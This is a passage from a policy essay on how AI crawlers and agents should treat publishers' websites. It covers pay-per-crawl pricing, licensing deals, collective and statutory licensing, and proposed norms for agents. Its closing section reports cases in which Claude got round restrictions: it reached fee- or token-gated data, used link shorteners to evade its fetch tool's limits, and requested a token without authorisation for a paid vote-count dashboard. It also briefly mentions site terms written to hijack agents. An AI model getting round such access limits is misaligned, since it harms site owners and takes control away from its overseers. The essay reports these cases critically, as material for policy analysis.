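| Keeps a copy for 30 minutes, like OpenAI | 3 | $0.0066 |
| Sends six requests at once and keeps a copy for a day or more, like xAI | 17 or more | $0.04 or more |
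| Keeps a copy for three days, like Anthropic | 300 | $0.66 |

The owner can't see how many answers each fetch supplies, so can't tell what price to charge. At a fifth of a cent, a company that keeps its copy for three days pays for one answer and gets the other 299 free. At 66 cents, the price is far too high for a page that one person asks about each month, and the company would use another gardening site. Charging per fetch also gives companies a reason to keep old copies longer, which makes their answers more out of date.

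Cloudflare seems to have reached a similar conclusion. On 1 July 2026 it said it was starting to turn the scheme into Pay Per Use, which pays a publisher when its content appears in an answer. Chowdhury describes this as an experiment with two smaller companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. Paying per answer ties payment to use, but publishers have to trust the AI company's count, because only the company knows how many answers it wrote. Chowdhury's signed receipts don't solve this, since they record the delivery of a page and not what happened to it later.

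The amounts are also small. In the earlier example, one AI company's bots fetched 4,000 pages a month from the gardening site. At the break-even price for a single answer, that comes to about $9 a month, so a $400 article would take almost four years to pay for itself. A big newspaper with millions of fetches and popular pages would do much better.

### Should your assistant pay if you wouldn't?

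Charging for every fetch treats a training crawler and a person's assistant alike. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI agent should owe whatever the person it represents would owe. If anyone can read the leaf curl article for free, an agent reading it for one gardener should be able to as well. If the article is behind a paywall, the gardener's subscription should cover the agent. They suggest publishers meter subscriptions in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, because AI companies already charge that way.

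The rule that an agent owes what its user would have owed is sensible for subscriptions but less convincing for free pages, whose readers bring in money by seeing advertisements. A gardener's visit earns the site two cents, while a visit from the gardener's agent, which ignores the advertisements, earns nothing. Under the rule, the agent owes two cents whenever it replaces a visit the gardener would have made. That is about nine times the break-even price per fetch, which is lower because most of the searches behind those fetches would not have brought the site a visit anyway.

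However, many fetches don't replace a visit. An agent that compares 30 gardening sites in a minute opens pages that its user would never have reached, so charging two cents for each page would greatly overcharge the user. A fair price depends on what the person would have done otherwise, and neither the site nor the agent has that information. A small flat price would be too high or too low in most cases but might still be right on average.

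### Deals for those who can get them

Most of the money that publishers have received from AI companies has come from private contracts. The best-known figures come from press reports, because the companies rarely publish their terms. News Corp's May 2024 agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. The *Journal* also reported that Amazon pays the *New York Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year, about 1% of the *Times*'s revenue. Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year.

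Google also pays some publishers directly. About 400 take part in its News AI licensing pilot, including the *Washington Post* and CNN, and press reports describe a separate test of payments for content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, though the test's terms remain unknown, according to Abu-Fadel. In 2025 Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers and promised them 80% of the income from a new subscription called Comet Plus.

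These deals don't bring readers back. Publishers with direct licences used to get noticeably more clicks from AI services than publishers without them. According to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), that advantage had essentially disappeared by the last quarter of 2025, as click-through rates from AI systems fell to about a sixth of their earlier level. Publishers without deals still got fewer clicks, but they had fewer to lose.

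Small publishers are unlikely to get contracts like these. AI companies sign with well-known titles, which are also the ones most able to sue. Local newspapers, regional broadcasters, publishers in smaller languages and individual writers are almost entirely absent from the market. A local newspaper may be the only source of reporting on its town's school board, but so few people ask about the town that an AI company can do without it.

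Marketplaces such as TollBit and ScalePost let a publisher sign up once, then detect AI bots, quote them a price and pass on any payment to the publisher. More than a dozen companies, including Cloudflare and Microsoft, now offer this or a similar service.

Brookings warns that these intermediaries could become the next gatekeepers. Google and Microsoft make the AI products that take readers away from publishers, and they are also building the systems that publishers hope will pay them for the loss. Most of the start-ups depend on venture capital, so a large technology company could buy them. Brookings compares this with online advertising, where independent companies began by serving publishers but Google ended up with an illegal monopoly.

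The commentary draws on a report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and gives no figures for the cut that the intermediaries take. The comparison with advertising is still a fair warning, because publishers again need a middleman that can see both sides of the trade. But no intermediary dominates yet, and for now the larger problem is that AI companies can decline to buy.

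### Bargaining as a group

Publishers have more bargaining power when many of them threaten to withdraw their pages together. Really Simple Licensing therefore includes a collective, modelled on the societies that collect royalties for songwriters. A radio station can't negotiate with every songwriter, so it pays a society for a licence to play the society's whole catalogue, and the society divides the money among its songwriters.

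Music's collective licensing model would be hard to copy for AI answers. When a radio station plays a song without paying, the broadcast itself is evidence. An AI answer that uses an article's facts but not its wording usually leaves no evidence that would help in court, and it may not need a licence at all. Competitors that set prices together may also break competition law, which is why American publishers have asked Congress for an exemption.

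Governments can require AI companies to pay publishers. Brookings recommends statutory licensing, in which the law lets AI companies use publishers' content at a rate set by a regulator or tribunal, and publishers can opt out to make their own deals. It reports that a study for the European Parliament also favours statutory licensing, partly because voluntary deals give AI companies patchy and biased data. Under a fixed rate, the gardening site would be paid without having to negotiate, provided that someone tracked whose pages the answers used.

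It also cites Australia and Canada as proof that laws can make platforms bargain with news publishers. In Canada, Google agreed to pay news organisations C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there to avoid paying. Google had shut Google News in Spain for a similar reason, and publishers there lost visits.

An AI company might likewise respond to a compulsory fee by leaving out a country's publishers. That would be harder if it wants to answer questions about the country, unless it can get the same facts from foreign outlets. A fee on the whole service, regardless of its sources, would remove the incentive to drop those publishers, but it would look a lot like a tax.

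### Who would lose from a web with tolls

The dispute between publishers and AI companies is already hurting archives and researchers. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has copied the web for years and gives the copies away. AI companies train on them, but researchers use them too. According to the IPTC's tracker, 41.3% of the news sites it checks block Common Crawl's bot, more than block OpenAI's GPTBot. Site owners who block the archive to keep their pages from AI companies also keep them from future historians.

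Terms based on use should do less damage to archives than rules about bots. Under the AI Preferences vocabulary, the gardening site's refusals don't apply to a library that stores a page without training a generative model on it or feeding it to one. terms.txt also has separate categories for archives and researchers, so a site can let them in for free. But many sites would have to choose that exemption, and owners who accept a default may never think about archives. Small archives would also have to learn to sign their requests.

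Tolls could also strengthen Google, the company publishers complain about most. Sites let Googlebot in for free because it collects pages for both search and AI, while they block or charge rival AI companies. Chowdhury cites Cloudflare's estimate that Google has access to about twice as much information as leading AI companies. If every site charged AI crawlers, OpenAI and new start-ups would pay, but Google would mostly go on as before. This is a strong argument for making Google separate its crawlers before tolls spread, although the British regulator chose a switch instead.

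For small sites, the objection is usually that all this is too much work. The computing is minor, since Chowdhury's prototype adds at most 0.65 milliseconds to a request on a single processor, which could therefore check about 1,500 requests a second. But someone still has to install it, choose prices and deal with payments, and $9 a month from each AI company would not justify that work for the owner of the gardening site. Most small sites would use only a service that handles everything by default.

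Defaults, however, give power to whoever sets them. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 new domains would block training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertisements unless the owner chose otherwise, and that it would apply the rule for the most restricted purpose to any crawler with several. Many owners will welcome this, but one company chose the default for all of them, and it also identifies the bots and handles the money in its payment scheme.

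Open standards limit this power, because a site can check signatures and quote prices from its own server without going through Cloudflare. Chowdhury designed terms.txt to work that way. The site would still have to spot scrapers that don't sign, and Cloudflare has a large advantage there because it can compare a suspicious visitor's behaviour across millions of other sites.

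## What should an AI agent do when it reads a site for someone?

If a person picks a page and only that person gets the result, an AI agent should be about as free to read the page as the person's browser. If the agent picks the pages itself, or its operator keeps copies to answer other people, it should follow the rules for crawlers. OpenAI and Google let their user-triggered fetchers ignore robots.txt because a person asked for the page, while Anthropic says its fetcher follows the file. The law hasn't settled which approach is right.

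### The agent as a browser

People may read the web with whatever software they like. A screen reader turns a page into speech for a blind reader, an ad blocker removes the advertisements, and a translation program replaces every word, all without checking robots.txt. The site sent its page to a person, who decides how to read it. On this view, using an agent to fetch and summarise an article is one more way of reading it.

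Bandara and colleagues turn this into a rule, under which an agent gets the same access as the person it represents, "no more, no less". A person can't lawfully copy a million pages for resale, so an agent can't either. They exclude training commercial models and collecting content to serve many users from the rule, because no individual reader does anything like either.

The argument is persuasive largely because of what would follow if it were wrong. A site that could choose its readers' software could refuse screen readers, or admit only the browser of a company that paid it. People have also always been able to ask someone else to read for them. A manager doesn't need publishers' permission to have an assistant read the morning papers and write a one-page summary.

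### The agent as a crawler

The opposing argument is that the site loses a visitor when an agent reads for someone. The server sends a page to an AI company's computer, a program reads it, and the user gets a few sentences somewhere else. Someone with an ad blocker still visits the site and may subscribe or come back, but a user who has an agent read the page doesn't visit at all. The manager's assistant reads for one person, but Meltwater sold extracts from the news to many subscribers and lost in court.

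The company behind the agent also decides which pages to open, how much of each to read and how long to keep the copy, which people using a browser decide for themselves. It does this for a huge number of people. Chen and colleagues cite figures from Cloudflare, which saw user-triggered fetching increase by a factor of over 15 in 2025.

Both arguments accurately describe some of what agents do. Chen and colleagues divide an agent's work into fetching a page, rewriting it for the model and reusing the copy, and an agent compares differently with a browser at each stage.

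### Fetching, rewriting, reusing

Fetching looks most like browsing when the user pastes in an address. One person wants one page, and in the tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers typically sent a single request for it. But an open question can set off 10 to 40 fetches, according to work by Sayyid and colleagues that Chen and colleagues cite, and the user chose none of those pages.

That difference affects whether an agent counts as a crawler. *Crawler best practices* (Illyes, Kuehlewind and Kohn, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, defines a crawler as a program that fetches pages "without direct human initiation of individual requests" and discovers new addresses as it goes. When someone asks which washing machine to buy, the agent initiates the individual requests. Read literally, the definition covers an agent that follows links from page to page, though it may not have been written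 with agents in mind. OpenAI's reason for its exemption, that a user starts each fetch, fits a pasted address much better than a shopping question.

When an agent rewrites a page, the closest precedent is not a browser or crawler but a transcoding proxy, a service that sits between reader and site and slims pages down for slow connections. Google's Web Light did this unless publishers sent a special instruction to keep their pages intact. Researchers found that such services removed content and advertisements. Their readers still got a version of the page, whereas an agent's user gets an answer and can't see what the software left out. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, lets sites forbid intermediaries to alter a page, but this doesn't restrict the program that finally uses it. The agent's main duty at this stage is to its user, who needs to know how much of the page the answer is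 based on.

The argument that an AI agent acts like its user's browser fails when the company reuses pages. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer one customer's question from a page they fetched for another, while a browser keeps copies only for the person who opened the page. When a company answers a second customer from a stored page, it sends the site no request on that customer's behalf, so it can't defend the use as the customer's own visit. It is running a shared cache, a store of copies that serves many people, and sites can already limit such caches with Cache-Control instructions.

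A company that claims a browser's exemption from robots.txt and also runs a shared cache gets the advantages of both a browser and a crawler. Google was more consistent in the tests, since its services never used a test page fetched for one customer to answer another. But the test pages were new, and according to Google's documentation, its fetching tool reads pages already in its index from a stored copy.

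### If every reader sent an agent

One way to judge a rule of conduct is to ask what would happen if everyone followed it. Suppose the rule is that an agent may read any open page for its user, whatever the site has refused. The gardening site's leaf curl article made a profit of $20 on 18,000 visits worth two cents each. Every 1% of readers who send an agent instead cost the site 180 visits, or $3.60:

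$20 ÷ $3.60 ≈ 5.6

So the article stops paying for itself once about 6% of its readers send agents.

The same calculation counts against ad blockers, which also cost the site two cents a reader. Defenders of the browser view can fairly reply that most people accept ad blockers anyway. But ad blocking is easier to accept while many readers still see the ads, and the test is what happens when nobody sees them.

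Server load also looks worse when everyone uses an agent. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose AI Overviews were hidden clicked 0.62 results per search on the searches affected. At 10 to 40 fetches per question, agents would request 16 to 65 times as many pages as those people did. That overstates the added load, because one question to an agent can replace several searches and the fetchers don't load a page's scripts, but the load would still be heavy for a small server.

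If every site refused every agent, people who depend on agents because they can't see a screen or don't know the language would lose much of the web. If agents ignored every request to stay out, sites would turn to logins and CAPTCHAs, which burden human readers too. Both sides would do better if sites refused only what they object to and agents obeyed those refusals.

### What the page was published for

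The test treats all pages alike, but a shop and a newspaper publish for different reasons. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to account for this in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argued that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it to another setting can be wrong even if it was never secret. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to an employer. One of her cases was public records, which people could always look up at a courthouse but now reach a very different audience online.

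Her subject was personal information, so the idea needs some stretching to cover a recipe, but there are customs about using published pages too. Cooks share recipes freely and like to be credited. Newspapers want people to talk about their stories but object when a rival rewrites them. Shops post prices so that customers will see them. An agent that tells a shopper a price is using it as the shop intended, but one that retells an investigation so fully that nobody needs to read the newspaper is using the story in a way the newspaper did not intend.

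Critics could say that this favours old habits over new ones, but Nissenbaum thought a new practice could override the old norms if it served the purposes of the setting better. An agent that brings local news to people who would never have opened the paper might qualify.

### A recipe, a swimming pool and a baking dish

What an AI agent should do when it reads a site for someone depends on the page and on what the site has refused to allow. For example, someone might ask an agent for a particular blog's lasagne recipe, the local newspaper's report on plans to close the swimming pool, and the price of a baking dish at a kitchen shop.

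| | Site refuses AI training only | Site refuses all bots | Page needs a subscription or login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Read it, credit the blog and link to it | Link to it and offer a similar recipe from another site | Use the user's subscription, or offer a free recipe |
| News report | Summarise it briefly and link to it | Link to it and use other outlets' reports | Use the user's subscription, or say what access costs |
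| Price | Give the price and the time of the check | Link to the shop's page | Log in only if the user asks and the shop's terms allow it |

When a site refuses only training, that is easy to respect. Reading a page to answer one person isn't training, so the agent may read all three. Afterwards, the company should keep the pages out of its training data, along with any conversation that quotes them at length.

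The hardest case is a site that refuses all bots. Someone who takes the browser view could argue that an owner who did this in 2005 was thinking of crawlers and can't have meant assistants that didn't exist yet. This is a good objection to old blanket rules, but it is much weaker when the owner has named ChatGPT-User, as many newspapers have.

The agent usually can't tell how old a rule is. If it obeys a rule the owner didn't mean, the user just has to open a link, but if it ignores one the owner did mean, it overrides the owner's only easy way of saying no. So it should obey, give the user the link and offer to help once the page is open. An agent built into the browser can then summarise what is on the screen, since the site has already had its visit. The extra click may earn the newspaper a few cents or a new subscriber, though some people will find it pointless.

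When a site has a paywall, what an agent may do depends on whether the user has paid. In Anthropic's app for scientists, Claude follows a sensible order. It looks for an open-access copy first, then tries routes for which the user or the user's library has access. Its instructions include the line "No key bypasses a paywall". The same order would work for the newspaper. A subscriber's agent may read the report to the subscriber and to nobody else. For someone without a subscription, the agent can look for free coverage but should not use a pirated copy.

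### Eight norms and the objections to them

An agent should name the company that operates it and the purpose of its request, because a site can't apply its other rules to a visitor it doesn't recognise. However, sites could use the name to discriminate. A shop could block agents to protect its advertising or show them higher prices, and Perplexity declined to give its shopping assistant a name by which Amazon could block it. People also have good reasons to keep their reading private, but an agent can name its operator without naming its user. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let sites tell wanted bots from unwanted ones without tying a request to a particular sender. Discrimination has no such technical fix, and some sites will use the name to block agents.

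Before fetching a page, the agent should read the site's terms, at least robots.txt and any preferences about AI use. A language model could also read the legal terms. But a site can write anything there, including absurd fees or instructions meant to hijack the agent. The agent should therefore treat terms as information about what the site allows. They can limit what it does on that site, but they can't give it new tasks or make it act against its user's interests.

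Load limits are the easiest norm to defend, because nobody can read a site whose server has crashed. Illyes and colleagues ask crawlers to back off when a server returns errors, and to avoid sending several requests for the same thing at once. Wikimedia reports that AI bots account for about 35% of its page views but more than 65% of the requests that use the most resources. The objection to backing off is that a person is waiting for the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest labeling each request as essential or exploratory, so that an overloaded server could deliver the page an answer depends on and delay the rest.

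If a site refuses an agent access, the agent shouldn't get around the refusal by changing its name, switching networks or fetching the page through another service. Evading refusals puts companies whose agents obey them at a disadvantage. But some refusals are mistakes, and a good human assistant would look for another way to get the page. An agent can handle most of these mistakes by telling its user, who can log in, ask the site's owner or open the page in a browser.

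Users also need to know what the agent didn't read. Chen and colleagues tested three companies' fetchers in detail, and none could read text that a page loads through JavaScript, a programming language that many sites use to fill in their pages. Anthropic's answers continued to describe one page as broken for up to about 11 hours after it was repaired. A wrong answer can be worse than a gap, as when GPT-4o invented a summary of an article that The Verge had blocked it from reading. Warnings may clutter an answer and people may skip them, so the agent can mention only the gaps that might change the answer. For instance, it could say that its account of the pool closure comes from two other outlets because the local paper blocked it.

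A copy fetched for one user should serve others only for as long as the site's caching instructions allow, and a page from behind a login should serve nobody else. These limits conflict with the aim of reducing load on the site, because sharing copies saves requests, which is why Illyes and colleagues recommend caching. HTTP already allows a compromise, in which a program checks with the server whether the page has changed before reusing a copy, and the server sends the page again only if it has. The site then receives a request for each reuse and can roughly count them. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's fetchers never sent these checks in the tests.

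An agent should cite and link to the page behind each claim, so that the user can check the answer and the site has some chance of a visit. Few people follow these links, so they compensate the site very little. Chen and colleagues also cite studies in which the citations of AI search engines often failed to support the statements beside them. Agents should therefore choose links more carefully, and links can't replace payment where a site asks for it.

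If a site charges for access, the agent should pay or skip the page. An agent with a budget could waste its user's money on useless pages, so the user should set a spending limit. A harder objection is that people who can't pay will get worse answers. Paywalls already put human readers who can't pay at a disadvantage, and libraries only partly make up for it.

### When the rules should give way

Accessibility is the strongest case for an exception. For someone who can't see the screen or use a mouse, opening the link is more than a small inconvenience. The agent should read a page aloud, simplify it or translate it for that person even if the site refuses AI, provided that nobody else gets the result. Sites shouldn't demand proof of a disability, so some people will use the exception for convenience. Sites would lose some visits, but that seems better than shutting out people who need the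 help. Paywalls would still apply, because a disabled reader's subscription covers their agent, just as anyone else's does.

Research has a long-standing claim to automated access. McKenna (2026), who works for Sequentum, a seller of web-scraping software, points out in *Best Practices for Responsible Web Data Collection* that universities, journalists and public interest groups have collected web data automatically for decades. Illyes and colleagues let research crawlers, including those that look for malware or privacy violations, skip any of the practices they recommend if the crawlers' operators document the reason.

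The weakness of a research exception is that the crawlers' operators decide for themselves what counts as research. Data collected for research can also be put to other uses, as when AI companies train on Common Crawl's copies. A narrower exception would let research crawlers ignore robots.txt but not load limits, and it would end when the pages went into a commercial product.

An agent doing public-interest work sometimes needs an exception to the duty to identify itself. A journalist checking whether a shop charges more in poor neighbourhoods has to see the page an ordinary customer would get, and the shop could show a named agent a different one. The shop's refusal to admit the agent might even be part of the story. But the editor who will answer for the exception should decide whether to make it, not the agent, because almost any refusal can look unjustified to someone who wants the data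 badly enough.

### What the published rules cover

The IETF draft is the most detailed published code of practice that bears on this question, but Illyes and colleagues wrote it for crawlers, which have no user waiting for an answer.

| Norm | What the crawler draft asks for |
|---|---|
| Identify yourself | A distinct name, published network addresses and a page that explains the bot |
| Read the stated terms | Respect for robots.txt and similar page-level controls, with no mention of terms in prose |
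| Obey load limits | Backing off after errors, and no overlapping requests for the same thing |
| Don't work around a refusal | No bypassing of logins, CAPTCHAs or paywalls unless the owner agrees |
| Tell the user what was not read | Nothing |
| Limit reuse | Support for caching instructions, and an explanation of how the operator uses the data |
| Cite and link | Nothing |
| Pay where asked | Nothing, beyond leaving paywalls alone |

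Many of the practices begin with "must", but the list itself begins with "should", so even the strictest are recommendations. Illyes and colleagues write that the vast majority of large crawlers already follow the practices, but that is hard to reconcile with what Kim and colleagues recorded at Duke. The draft has no formal standing and was due to expire on 23 October 2026.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models, published in September 2026, covers an agent's choices more directly. Under the draft, a model should give up on a task if it could finish only by getting round the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. That would settle the hard cases above if the rules include a website's refusal as well as the instructions of Microsoft and its customers. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans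 to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows why a rule like Microsoft's is needed. In October the company described actions Claude had taken during testing and internal use, some of them on real websites. For example, Claude had worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and had used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It still cut off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

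Anthropic's promise to follow robots.txt covers only its named bots, but an agent that can run commands can request pages in other ways. Anthropic therefore also has to train the model to stop when a site refuses access, or block those other requests.

Claude once requested a token, without human authorisation, to query a dashboard of Georgia vote counts, although the data normally costs money, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*. The counts were publicly available totals, so an agent left to judge the public interest could easily have concluded that it was entitled to them. Anthropic has since added safeguards to block similar actions.
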